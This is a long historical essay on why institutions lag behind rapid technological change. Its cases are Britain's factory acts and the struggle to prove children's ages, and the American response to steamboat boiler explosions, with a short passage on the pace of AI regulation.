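# How institutions lost and regained their bearings during past bursts of rapid change

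## What does it mean for an institution to lose its bearings?

Several times since the late eighteenth century, a new technology has spread faster than governments, courts and the public could learn how it was affecting them. Mechanised factories did this in Britain, steamboats on American rivers, and railways in both countries. In the twentieth century, officials had to make decisions about the wartime organisation of science, the atomic bomb and the early internet with little useful precedent. Sociologists, historians and lawyers have tried to explain why institutions so often responded late and what allowed some of them to recover.

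An institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules through which a society makes decisions that most people accept. Examples include courts, legislatures, government agencies and professional bodies. A navigator takes bearings from fixed marks on the shore. The equivalent for an institution is a reference point, which is a fact, measure, category, procedure or text that people accept even when they disagree about policy. One example is the legal limit for ozone in outdoor air. A factory owner and an environmental campaigner can disagree for years about whether the limit is worth its cost while both accept the measured ozone level.

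An institution is overloaded when its cases are too many, too strange or too fast for its procedures to handle. An overloaded institution may still have its bearings. A court with a five-year backlog of ordinary debt suits is overloaded, but its judges still know what a debt is. An institution loses its bearings when overload takes away its reference points, so that the people before it can no longer agree on what is happening, let alone what to do.

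### Three sources of overload

The simplest reason an institution loses its bearings is that it has more cases than it can handle. Under the common law, the body of rules that English and American judges build up case by case, a person hurt through someone else's neglect could sue for damages. That procedure suited a village with occasional injuries, such as a man gored by a loose bull. The statistician Frederick Hoffman estimated that by 1913, industrial accidents in the United States were killing about 25,000 people a year and disabling another 700,000 for four weeks or longer. A state commission in Ohio found that injured workers who sued waited just over a year on average. Agencies have the same problem when several technologies arrive together. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, describes how regulators who prioritize one technology delay their attention to the rest.

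Novelty works differently, because a single case can be enough to disorient an institution. In vitro fertilisation created embryos outside the body, which had not existed before. When businesses took up computers, lawyers had to ask whether stored data counted as "writing" under statutes that require a written contract or will, and whether software was tangible property for sales tax. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) collects these examples and sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds. People may want a special law to ban, limit or encourage the new activity. They may not know how an existing rule applies to it. The rule may plainly apply but cover too much or too little. Or the rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true. Uncertain rules and ill-fitting rules are both failures of category, which hiring more judges does not fix.

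Speed becomes a problem when the subject of a decision changes before an institution can finish deciding. This can happen even to an agency with only one decision to make. Margan gives the example of machine learning, where a technology's scale and uses may change before regulators finish drafting a rule, leaving the rule out of date when it takes effect.

Distinguishing volume, novelty and speed matters because each needs a different remedy. More staff and money help an institution handle volume, a new definition can resolve novelty, and speed requires quicker decisions or ones that the institution can easily revise. The three problems also make one another worse. For example, a case that fits no category takes longer to decide, so the queue behind it grows.

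### Four explanations of the gap

The oldest relevant idea is cultural lag, which the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed in 1922. Ogburn distinguished material culture (houses, machines, raw materials, products) from what he called adaptive culture, the customs, laws and beliefs by which people adjust to material conditions. Material culture usually changes first, and until adaptive culture catches up, old rules govern conditions they do not fit.

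Ogburn's main test case was the American law on industrial accidents. From about 1840, courts let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's negligence. Ogburn judged that industry had outgrown these rules by some point between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had replaced them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century, with workmen's compensation, a scheme of set payments that did not depend on winning a lawsuit. Ignorance of the remedy cannot explain the delay, since Germany had such a scheme in 1884. Ogburn listed a division of interests among the general causes of lag. Workers suffered the injuries, while society as a whole, including the people who would have to pay, made the law.

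The beginning of that lag is harder to date than the end. Nobody had counted the accidents of 1870, so Ogburn estimated 3,500 deaths by applying a death rate from 1913, about one per thousand men, to the 3.5 million men in industrial work in 1870. Whether that many deaths made a new law due is still a judgement. According to the thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept for this subjectivity, but it lasted because it let social scientists criticise society while appearing only to measure it.

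Ogburn described a delay in law and custom generally, while Beniger (1986), in *The Control Revolution*, focused on information. Steam power raised the speed, volume and complexity of production and transport in nineteenth-century America, and the means of keeping track of them did not keep up. Beniger called the result a crisis of control. Companies lost shipments and mislaid freight cars for months, and there were fatal train wrecks, such as the 1841 collision on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts. The response was a long series of inventions for handling information, from the telegraph and the telephone to punch-card processing. *Chaos and control*, an essay on the book, ranks bureaucracy first among them, meaning the arrangement of people into a hierarchy that processes information. So for Beniger, filing systems and chains of command are technologies just as locomotives are, and a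 society can have too few of them.

The theory has a narrow base. Shalizi (1995), in a review of *The Control Revolution*, admired the history but noted that it covers little outside the United States and has little on the military, which depends on command and control. *The social and technological origins of the information society* has since examined the theory for England between 1830 and 1900. The theory is useful for studying institutions because it makes the loss of bearings concrete. For example, a railway manager who does not know where the trains are lacks facts that goodwill and legal authority cannot supply.

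The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, helps explain why institutions don't act before a crisis. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and control is, in Collingridge's words, "costly and slow". The dilemma is worst when harm takes years to appear, unlike an explosion, which is obvious immediately even if its cause stays unclear for a long time.

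Collingridge's argument around the dilemma was largely about remedies, though readers often take the dilemma as a reason for despair. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with that argument. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and watching for entrenchment. For example, a system made of many small units is easier to change than one made of a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. On this view, an institution can act under ignorance if it limits the harm a mistake can do and remains able to correct it.

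The fourth idea, the pacing problem, is that the gap is widening. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert led a project of that name at Arizona State University, and their book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) brings together the case that technology is accelerating while the law is not. Marchant's chapter splits the problem into two parts. The first is that many laws assume that conditions will not change. For example, in 1990 Congress set a graduated scale of duties for states with too much ozone in their air, and tied the scale to the standard of the day, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. Another provision required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed both the level and the way of measuring it in 1997, the scale stopped making sense, and years of litigation and rewriting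 followed.

The institutions themselves are also slowing down. A legislature can take up only a few of the matters before it in a session, and it often needs a focusing event, a sudden disaster that puts a known problem at the top of the political agenda. After it acts, it may not return to the subject for decades. Agencies need more analysis than they once did to get a rule past the courts, and some have nearly stopped making rules. Courts deliberately follow precedent because people need to be able to predict their decisions. Marchant concedes that researchers disagree about how much rulemaking has slowed and why.

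The European Union met the pacing problem while drafting its AI Act. Tekla Emborg recounts in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT, which answers questions on almost anything, came out after the proposal, and negotiators were still arguing over how to include such models in the last weeks of 2023. But some delay is deliberate. Margan points out that regulators often wait until a technology has matured, since many technologies fail and an early rule may fit badly.

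### Is the law really behind?

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, rejects this account entirely. General law on injury, contract, property and crime predates each new technology and applies to it from the start. "Fraud is still fraud", whether a person or a machine writes the message. In Dickinson's history, from the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, and the resulting special rules protect established firms and age badly. Dickinson argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that a detailed rule would need, and that judges make smaller mistakes by extending old principles case by case. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, likewise holds that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it.

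The ozone scale is good evidence for Dickinson, because a detailed statute failed within seven years. Ogburn's example of accident law is evidence against him. A general law of negligence was in force throughout, but for decades judges adapted it in employers' favour. Passing a statute on employers' liability was not enough in New York, where insurers still paid out on only about one in eight reported injuries during the first decade of the twentieth century.

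Bennett Moses offers a better description than a race between law and technology, since nobody has shown that either moves through measurable stages of progress. Observers can instead identify particular problems, some of which old law handles well. A general rule against negligence covers a new machine from its first use. But to apply the rule, a court must know why the machine failed, how often such machines fail, and what a careful owner would have done. This information is missing in a period of rapid change, and a legislature needs it just as much to write a special statute.

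### Four dates

Ogburn's lag is hard to measure because it starts when the law ought to have changed, and people can always dispute when that was. Events are easier to date, and four of them can be used to compare cases as different as steamboats and computer networks.

- *First serious harm*: the earliest recorded death, injury, loss or danger of a kind that kept recurring.
- *Agreed account of the cause*: the point at which the main parties to the dispute accept an explanation. Often it comes from an accident inquiry, an investigation that establishes and publishes the cause of a failure, as distinct from a trial that assigns blame.
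- *Enforceable rule*: a law or other requirement that someone can make people obey. Many such rules depend on inspection, which is examination by someone with a right of entry who does not answer to the party examined. Some adopt a standard, a written technical requirement that many parties follow whether or not a law compels them.
- *Measured effect*: the first figures that show whether the harm declined.

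The recovery lag is the time from the first serious harm to an enforceable rule that rests on an agreed account of the cause. A law that Parliament or Congress passes in a panic, on a mistaken theory, does not end the lag. The sequence resembles the one the historian Oliver MacDonagh drew from the growth of Victorian administration, but in real cases steps are missing or out of order. The scheme also fits accidents better than war, where the "harm" is a military danger and the dates are less exact.

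American workplace accidents show how the dates work in practice. An injured railway worker's suit had reached a South Carolina court by 1841. The explanation that eventually prevailed was that machine work itself produces a steady toll of injuries, no matter who is careless. That explanation has no single date, though state commissions were gathering figures for it by about 1910. General compensation laws came into force in the states from about 1911. The recovery lag was therefore about seventy years, some twenty more than Ogburn's figure, but only because it is measured here from a recorded injury. Between 1912 and 1917, the frequency of accidents fell by about half in a group of plants covering about a quarter of the iron and steel industry. Ogburn did not credit the laws with the whole decline, since employers also had their own reasons to stop losing trained men.

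An institution has regained its bearings when people argue about what should be done and no longer about what is happening, even if nobody has won the argument. Under the old law, people argued over whose carelessness had caused each injury. By 1922 they complained that workmen's compensation paid too little, that its medical service needed improvement, and that the laws did not cover perhaps a quarter of employees. These disagreements were serious, and money and class interest still drove them, but they were about what to do. Agreement alone is weaker evidence of recovery because people can agree on a false cause, which is the reason for keeping the fourth date.

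With artificial intelligence, these dates may fall too late to matter. Developers now replace frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, within months. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models, could serve as a reference point, but it no longer distinguishes the leading models once they all pass it. AI-speed change means that AI's capabilities shift markedly within months, less time than it takes to pass most laws, hold most trials or set most standards. At that speed, a two-year inquiry might correctly explain why a system failed, but only after people have stopped using it. If inspection, inquiries and standards can't be made to establish common facts fast enough, institutions will have to find another source of those facts or slow the development of AI.

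## How did Britain make its factory laws enforceable?

Britain had laws on factory children for thirty-one years before it paid anyone to enforce them. The first, the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802, set a limit of twelve hours' work a day for pauper children whom parishes sent from workhouses to live and work, without wages, in country cotton mills. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner, introduced the bill. Each year, county magistrates were to appoint two visitors with no stake in the mills, who could enter at any time and report in writing on what they saw.

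This was inspection on paper, but the visitors were unpaid, and Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* describes how the arrangement decayed. Magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments later declined. The visitors seldom reported, and owners increasingly failed to register their mills, though Peel was one of the few who still did.

Early mills needed running water, which was often far from any town, and many relied on apprentices. According to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, the steam engine then let owners build in towns and hire children from local families. The 1802 Act did not protect those children, so it became the kind of rule Bennett Moses describes, one whose premise is no longer true.

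Parliament's next attempt, in 1819, covered all children in cotton mills. It banned work under the age of nine and limited work to twelve hours a day up to sixteen, but it relied on parents to vouch for a child's age. An Act of 1831 banned night work under twenty-one. A Manchester solicitor gave evidence that these limits had little effect. In one case, a mill refused night work to a child whose mother gave the child's age as under fifteen. Within a few months, another mill was employing the same child with a certificate giving the age as twenty-one.

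Members of Parliament also lacked an account of mill conditions that both sides would accept. In 1832 Michael Sadler, who wanted a shorter working day, gathered a mass of testimony about cruelty and exhaustion. Nardinelli notes in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that the witnesses were coached, and that even Friedrich Engels, a fierce critic of the factories, rejected Sadler's report as too biased. In 1833 the government sent its own commissioners to the textile districts. They reported that some mills employed children of five, and described stunted growth and deformed limbs. Parliament passed a new Act that August.

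### What the 1833 Act added

The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* applied to textile mills driven by steam or water. The Act banned the employment of children under nine, except in silk mills. Children aged nine to twelve could work at most nine hours a day and forty-eight a week, and had to attend school for two hours a day. Those aged thirteen to seventeen could work at most twelve hours a day and sixty-nine a week, and could not work at night. The nine-hour limit took effect in stages and did not cover twelve-year-olds until March 1836.

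In the Act, Parliament attributed the evasion of earlier laws partly to the lack of officers "whose special Duty it was" to enforce them, so it created four inspectors. They could enter any working mill by day or night, question anyone there on oath, demand registers and make rules that bound every owner. They could also try offenders themselves and fine them up to £20, with almost no right of appeal. Leonard Horner, the most influential of the early inspectors, earned £1,000 a year and paid his own travelling expenses out of it, according to Martin's study *Leonard Horner*.

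The inspectors had to report to the government at least twice a year on the state of the mills, and to meet twice a year to make their rules as uniform as they could. Parliament also made a mill owner liable if a child limited to nine hours' work stayed near the machinery for longer than that, which spared inspectors the difficult task of proving that the child had been working.

Britain had too few inspectors to enforce its factory laws. Horrell and Oxley's *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England* puts the number of mills at about 4,000. The inspectors had eight assistants, who could enter a mill's schoolroom and counting-house but not its manufacturing rooms.

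### Proving a child's age

The hours a child could lawfully work changed at ages nine and thirteen, but no document reliably proved a child's age. Parish registers recorded baptism, which might come long after birth, and many families outside the Church of England did not baptise young children at all. According to Kirby's *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and Physical Growth* (2014), the inspectors soon found the age clauses "largely inoperable". Parents knew roughly how old their children were, but they had a reason to lie, and employers who wanted the labour had a reason to believe them. Children brought in about 28 per cent of household income in factory families, by an estimate that Horrell and Oxley cite.

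Parliament relied on a medical opinion in place of a document proving age. A surgeon or physician examined the child and certified that it had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a child of at least nine, and an inspector or magistrate countersigned the certificate. To work the longer hours, a young person needed a certificate that they were over the age limit. The weakness was that the Act let any local surgeon sign. Edwin Saunders, in *The Teeth a Test of Age* (1837), recalled that an official inquiry had wanted specially appointed medical men from outside the neighbourhood, because a local practitioner might depend on the parents for business.

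In May 1836 the MP J. S. Poulter told the Commons that he could name children of eleven who had been certified as thirteen. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* includes his speech and a letter from James Harrison, a doctor in Preston who examined factory children. Harrison wrote that employers and parents rarely told the truth about age, so he judged it by height. He required a child to be at least 4 feet 1 inch tall to be certified as eleven, 4 feet 2 inches for twelve, and 4 feet 3 inches for thirteen.

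Harrison was writing to Leonard Horner, who took over the Lancashire district in 1836. Horner gave his surgeons a similar rule. Unless a child was unusually muscular, a child under 3 feet 10 inches without shoes did not look nine, and one under about 4 feet 3½ inches did not look thirteen. He added that a surgeon could write "thirteen" for a child he knew to be twelve, if the child had the strength and appearance of thirteen.

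A minimum height gave every surgeon the same test. It also helped to expose a common fraud, in which a girl of thirteen went to the surgeon under the name of her ten-year-old sister. Someone could later measure the child in the mill and compare her height with the one on the certificate. Parents responded by packing cotton into their children's stockings. Saunders quotes a report that this added an inch or an inch and a quarter, which equaled a full year of age on Harrison's scale.

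Even an honest measurement of height could not settle a child's age, because children of the same age differ in height by far more than a year's growth. Saunders complained that Horner's minimum height for nine-year-olds was at least two inches below the average heights that other investigators had found. But a minimum had to be below the average, or it would wrongly exclude about half of all nine-year-olds, and the lower it was, the more tall children of seven and eight would wrongly pass.

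Horner looked abroad for a better standard and found none, so on 12 October 1836 he asked surgeons to collect the data. They were to measure working-class children in ordinary health, separate boys from girls, and include only those whose real ages they could establish with "tolerable certainty". He published the results, covering 16,402 children aged eight to fourteen, in March 1837. The survey required children of known age, although it was needed because such children were scarce. It also found that girls were taller than boys from about ten and a half to fourteen, so under any single minimum height girls would tend to pass for thirteen sooner than boys.

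Horner conceded that teeth might be a better guide to age than height, though he thought them useless as evidence of strength. Charles Wing, a campaigner against the factory system, took up the suggestion and asked several dentists for their opinion. One of them was Saunders, then twenty-two according to Richards's *Dentistry in England in the 1840s*. Permanent teeth come through in a fairly regular order between the ages of about seven and fourteen. Saunders expected a child of nine to have all eight permanent incisors and the first four permanent molars, and a child of thirteen to have the canines and second molars as well. He examined 1,046 children, mostly in London charity schools, and addressed the results to Parliament.

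| | Aged nine | Aged thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Children examined | 708 | 338 |
| Had every tooth expected at that age | 389 | 175 |
| Passed when Saunders allowed for missing teeth | 530 | 294 |
| Would have seemed too young | 178 | 44 |

For nine-year-olds, Saunders counted a fourth tooth as present if the other three of its kind had come through. He was more lenient with thirteen-year-olds, and included in his total children with only two of their four second molars. Judged by their teeth, none of the nine-year-olds seemed more than a year too young. He contrasted this with the heights of two eight-year-old boys at the Foundling Hospital, the younger of whom was five and a half inches taller. An anonymous review of January 1838, also headed *The Teeth a Test of Age*, concluded that the evidence established that teeth were a better test than any other yet proposed.

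Saunders recorded how many nine-year-olds would pass for nine, but he did not test whether eight-year-olds would also pass for nine, or twelve-year-olds for thirteen, though these were the children who mattered most to an inspector. He also relied on the schools for the children's true ages, and doubted a few of those ages. However, *The Teeth from a Medico-Legal Aspect*, a note of 1883, reports that a much larger set of examinations by another dentist, S. Cartwright, broadly confirmed his general findings.

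### Were Horner's rules lawful?

On 20 March 1837, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the House of Commons had before it a motion about Horner's instructions from Lord Ashley, a leading advocate of factory reform. Lord John Russell, the minister responsible, spoke first. He had received a complaint in January and consulted the government's law officers, who thought that a surgeon could not judge a child's age from strength and appearance alone while ignoring other evidence of it. Russell had told Horner to comply with their opinion. He believed that Horner had only wanted to prevent fraud, and Ashley dropped his motion. When another member asked for the legal reasoning, the Attorney-General declined to explain a complicated question "in the off-hand manner" that the member required.

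Each side could cite the wording of the 1833 Act. The certificate for younger children described their strength and appearance, and Parliament had made it sufficient evidence of their age. But another section spared an employer who had not obtained a certificate of age for an older child, if the child was in fact old enough.

Horner and his critics also disagreed about the purpose of the age limit. Horner cared whether a child was strong enough for the work. Saunders replied that a big child who was still growing fast might cope less well with long hours than a small one, and that Parliament had chosen age for that reason. Measuring children more accurately could not have settled this disagreement, because the two men wanted to measure different things.

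### Birth certificates and the Act of 1844

Civil registration of births began in England and Wales in 1837, or in 1838 by Kirby's dating. It created an official record of birth dates, but only for children born after it started. By Kirby's reckoning, 1846 was the first year in which a nine-year-old could bring reliable proof of age to a mill. Those children turned thirteen, the age at which they could work longer hours, in about 1850. Scotland required registration only from 1854, so inspectors there could not properly enforce the age limits until the mid-1860s.

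In the early registers, clerks often left the space for a child's name blank, and some registrars, who earned a fee for each entry, made entries up. Horner did not trust the new documents much. Martin found that in 1852 he was still telling surgeons to judge children by their strength and appearance and to accept documents only in disputed cases. She thinks this instruction was probably unlawful.

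Before the registers became useful, Parliament passed the Factory Act of 1844, which let the inspectors appoint the certifying surgeons, as the earlier inquiry had wanted. *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (You and Tertzakian, 2026) explains that mills now had to obtain and keep a certificate for each child. The inspectors' assistants could now enter the workrooms. The inspectors lost their powers to try cases and make rules, but the Act included many of the rules they had already made. It also lowered the minimum age to eight, but cut the normal day for children under thirteen to six and a half hours, with three hours of school. Women came under the same limits as young people aged thirteen to seventeen.

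Martin describes an informal policy among the inspectors of taking as few cases to court as possible. Horner usually dealt with false certificates by warning the owner and extracting a promise, but he went to court more readily over long hours. Some magistrates were themselves manufacturers, and they could acquit on a technicality, impose a trivial fine or ignore the intimidation of witnesses. Owners also hid evidence. In 1850 Horner visited a mill at Earby, saw one of the owners running towards it, and found nothing wrong inside. After an anonymous letter, a colleague and a police superintendent went to the mill and found thirteen illegally employed children in the privies.

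Hours could be as hard to prove as ages. Some owners worked children in overlapping shifts, known as false relays, so that an inspector who found a child at a machine could not tell how long the child had been there. In 1853 Parliament required each mill to employ all its protected workers within the same twelve hours, from six to six or from seven to seven. An inspector could then tell from the time of day whether a protected worker was there illegally. Horner had campaigned for this change, as he had for others, by sending ministers draft bills and detailing the law's defects in his official reports. Inspectors who discover the gaps in a law and press for a better one are central to MacDonagh's model of Victorian government.

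Complaints about the treatment of mill children go back to at least 1796. Counting from that year, the recovery lag was thirty-seven years if it ended with the 1833 Act and forty-eight if it ended with the 1844 Act. 1844 is the better end date because until then the surgeon who decided whether the age limits applied to a child did not have to be chosen by an inspector.

### Did the Acts reduce child labour?

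The inspectors' returns to the government recorded a large fall in the share of children among mill workers, but they depended on the same doubtful proof of age as the law itself. Tuttle reports figures that the historian S. J. Chapman drew from the returns in 1904: children under thirteen made up 13.4 per cent of mill workers in 1835 and 4.7 per cent in 1838. Nardinelli notes that the inspectors did not begin to enforce the Act until after the 1835 count, so the timing is consistent with the Act having an effect. But an eleven-year-old with a certificate for thirteen could keep working in the mill without being counted as a child.

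The share then stayed near 5 per cent until 1850 and rose to 10.4 per cent by 1869, when the inspectors had better powers and documents. Whatever effect the Acts had in the 1830s, they did not start a steady decline in child labour.

Nardinelli attributes the decline in child labor to technology and rising incomes instead. In 1835 the proportion of children was at least 50% higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones, so the spread of steam would have reduced it under any law. He also points to the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine. He thinks fines were too small to outweigh the profit from a child's work, and concludes that the Acts "did not cause the long-term decline in child labor" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023). Galbi (1994) adds that the share of children in English cotton mills had already fallen significantly before any effective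 law. Early mills hired mostly children because adults new to factory work were not very productive, but the supply of experienced adults grew with the industry.

Another economist, Marvel, argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that large mills supported the law along with the humanitarians because they stood to gain if it weighed more heavily on their competitors. Water-powered mills, which employed a higher share of children, were an obvious target. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) finds the idea credible but doubts that Marvel proved it. The Act itself gives some reason for doubt, since it let water-powered mills work extra hours to make up for time lost to drought or flood.

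The newest evidence fits neither explanation well. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) concludes that neither new machinery nor the early Acts reduced children's factory work quickly. The study took the age certificates and school registers of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt Mills in Derbyshire, and looked for the same children in the 1851 census. The census had missed about a third of the children in factory work. After correcting for this, the study estimates that textile factories employed nearly 60,000 children under thirteen in 1851, compared with about 56,000 in 1835. Quarry Bank kept hiring children after it installed the latest self-acting mules in 1838. Two firms are a narrow base, although they are the only ones the researchers could find with such full records.

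The number of children in the mills is a poor test of laws that mainly limited their hours. In a cotton mill, the legal maximum for a ten-year-old was sixty-nine hours a week under the Act of 1831, forty-eight under the Act of 1833, and about thirty-nine from 1844. Chapman and an earlier historian, Ernst von Plener, believed that the Acts shortened working hours. Nobody has figures for the hours children worked across the industry, and the false relays show that some owners cheated. But the registers from Quarry Bank and the Strutt Mills record child workers' daily school attendance, and new spinning machinery gave owners no obvious reason to send them to school.

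## How did the United States learn to prevent steamboat boiler explosions?

Nobody knew why steamboat boilers exploded, so Americans who wanted to prevent the explosions had a more basic problem than British factory inspectors, who knew what they needed to prove even when they could not prove it. The first fatal explosion on an American steamboat was aboard the *Washington*, on the Ohio River in June 1816, when scalding water burst out over the crew. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, another 230 steamboats blew up over the next three decades, 185 of them on western waters.

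Western boats ran at high pressure because they had to travel upstream against strong currents. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, puts their early pressures at 50 to 125 pounds per square inch, compared with 4 to 8 for the older engines on calmer eastern rivers. The standard western boiler was an iron cylinder about 42 inches across and up to 32 feet long, lying on its side with a fire under one end. Wide tubes called flues carried the hot gases back through the water. The top of a flue might be only an inch below the surface. If the water level dropped and exposed a flue, the iron could turn red-hot, soften and collapse.

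Men on the river knew that low water in the boiler and explosions went together, but they disagreed about the reason. Some thought that the heat split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that cold water flashed into steam when it entered an overheated boiler. Some people blamed electricity. Many western steamboat men thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, while critics of their boats blamed high pressure itself. Others considered the machinery sound and blamed the engineers' drunkenness, racing and neglect.

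Each theory implied a different remedy. An inventor who blamed the explosions on hydrogen had little reason to improve the safety valve, and an engineer who feared only sudden jumps in pressure could watch it rise slowly without alarm.

### The Franklin Institute experiments

Congress knew no more about boiler explosions than the steamboat men did. After an explosion in New York harbour in 1824, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure boilers, but it had almost no information about them and the proposal failed. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people, and the House told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them, saying that explosions were none of the government's business.

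The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the promotion of the "mechanic arts", had meanwhile appointed a committee of seventeen scientists, mechanics and manufacturers. The committee planned to send out questionnaires because it could not afford experiments. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list that he expected to cost about $1,500. Historians generally consider the payment the first federal grant for scientific research.

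Questionnaires would probably have settled little, because the people nearest to a boiler when it burst often died. The biography *Alexander Dallas Bache* quotes Bache's complaint, in the committee's general report of 1836, that even honest survivors tended to doubt anything that would have put them at fault. With experiments, the committee could create the suspected conditions and see what happened.

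The work lasted from 1831 to 1836. One group built an iron boiler three feet long and a glass one fourteen inches long that let them compare the gauge's reading with the true water level. To test the flash theory, they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam. The pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell. They also showed that water did not break up into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In a quarry outside Philadelphia, they fed steam gradually into a test boiler until it burst, showing that an explosion did not require a sudden jump in pressure.

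They also tested fusible alloys, metals that melt at a low, known temperature. French law required steamboats to carry plugs or discs made of them, which were supposed to melt and release steam or set off an alarm if the boiler overheated. The group found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made it unreliable. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube that let heat through but shielded it from the pressure.

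A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how well iron and copper kept their strength at high temperatures, and reported its results in 1837. Together the two groups explained that a boiler burst when the pressure inside exceeded the strength of its metal, either because the pressure was too high or because poor construction, wear or overheating had weakened the boiler. Bache thought it just as important to have shown "what are certainly not causes", since inventors had been designing remedies for these false causes.

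### Why the findings hardly reached engineers

The Institute printed only 500 copies of the report, though it also published the work in instalments in its journal. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, conclude that few people who worked on the rivers knew of the report. Steamboat traffic was growing much faster than the supply of trained men. By their figures, the total distance travelled by passengers and crew on western steamboats rose from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 768 million in 1840. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Nobody examined engineers before they took charge of a boiler, so they could find work without knowing anything about the physics of steam.

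The report had not settled the matter in Washington either. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce blamed a very large share of western explosions on passengers crowding to one side of a boat at a landing. By its account, the boat tilted, water ran from the higher boilers into the lower ones, and the bare flues overheated. That much was plausible, but the committee added that water then rose as spray into the overheated steam and instantly became more steam. Bache's group had looked for this effect and found the opposite.

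In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, investigated the causes of boiler explosions again. His report included long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work, by then more than ten years old, and the government issued 10,000 copies in 1849. Langlois and colleagues call that year "arguably a watershed" in popular understanding of steam, but they infer this from the number of copies printed, which does not show that engineers read the report.

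At least one engineer refused such reading the following year. Bernhardt tells of a captain at New Orleans who saw the steamboat *Knoxville* explode in December 1850. The captain wrote that the boat's engineer had turned down a pamphlet on explosions earlier that day, saying that he understood his business and had no use for such books. The captain took this as proof of ignorance, but the engineer may have taken the pamphlet for an advertisement, since its author, Cadwallader Evans, was also using it to promote a safety device he had invented.

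### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 120 people. The Franklin Institute had recommended inspections, penalties and minimum technical standards. Congress adopted inspections and penalties but almost none of the technical standards. In August 1852, Congress replaced most of this scheme for passenger steamers.

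| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose local inspectors | The federal district judge | The judge, the customs collector and a supervising inspector, with the Treasury Secretary's approval |
| Inspectors' pay | $5 from the owner for each inspection | An annual salary of $200 to $2,000, depending on the district |
| Boiler inspection | Every six months, with no set test | Every year, with a water-pressure test at 1.5 times working pressure |
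| Maximum working pressure | None | 110 pounds per square inch for high-pressure boilers |
| Boiler iron | No rule | Stamped wrought-iron plates of a minimum thickness |
| Boat stopped at a landing | Crew had to open the safety valve | Boat needed a water supply that worked even when it was not moving |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire "experienced and skilful" ones | Inspectors examined and licensed them for a year at a time |
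| False certificates | No specific penalty | A fine of up to $500, six months in prison, or both |

Under the 1838 Act, the $5 fee was an inspector's only pay, so an inspector who failed boilers risked losing customers. British surgeons who depended on mill families for business had the same bad incentive. The Senate committee reported in 1840 that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board, on the captain's word that everything was in good condition. Under the 1852 Act, owners still paid, at $20 to $35 a year for each boat, but the money went to the Treasury, and inspectors received the same salary whatever they decided. They could not inspect a boat in which they had an interest. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw the other inspectors and met at least once a year to make their rules uniform.

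Paying inspectors salaries would have achieved little if they could still certify any boiler that looked sound. In 1840 the Senate committee called water pressure the only practicable test of a boiler's strength. An inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped in more until the pressure reached the required level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. The committee noted that inspectors seldom if ever used the test because the law did not require it. Three years later, Congress was still asking a panel of examiners whether it was the best method.

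The test pressure was 1.5 times the working pressure, a ratio of 165 to 110. Congress set a limit of 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good plate at least a quarter inch thick, and told inspectors to rate other boilers by comparing their strength with that one's. The stress in a cylindrical boiler's wall is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness. For the standard boiler, this was 110 × 42 ÷ (2 × 0.25), or 9,240 pounds per square inch. A 48-inch boiler made of the same plate would reach that stress at about 96 pounds per square inch, so the rule would have limited it to that pressure.

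People could use a boiler's test result as a reference point whatever their theory of explosions. Even those who still blamed hydrogen for explosions could accept that a boiler had held 165 pounds of pressure. A cold test could not show what would happen if the flues ran dry, so the Act also required gauges, fusible alloys, and enough water to cover the flues by four inches. The older rule about opening the valve at landings may have done harm because, as the Senate committee pointed out, letting off steam without pumping in water lowered the water level further.

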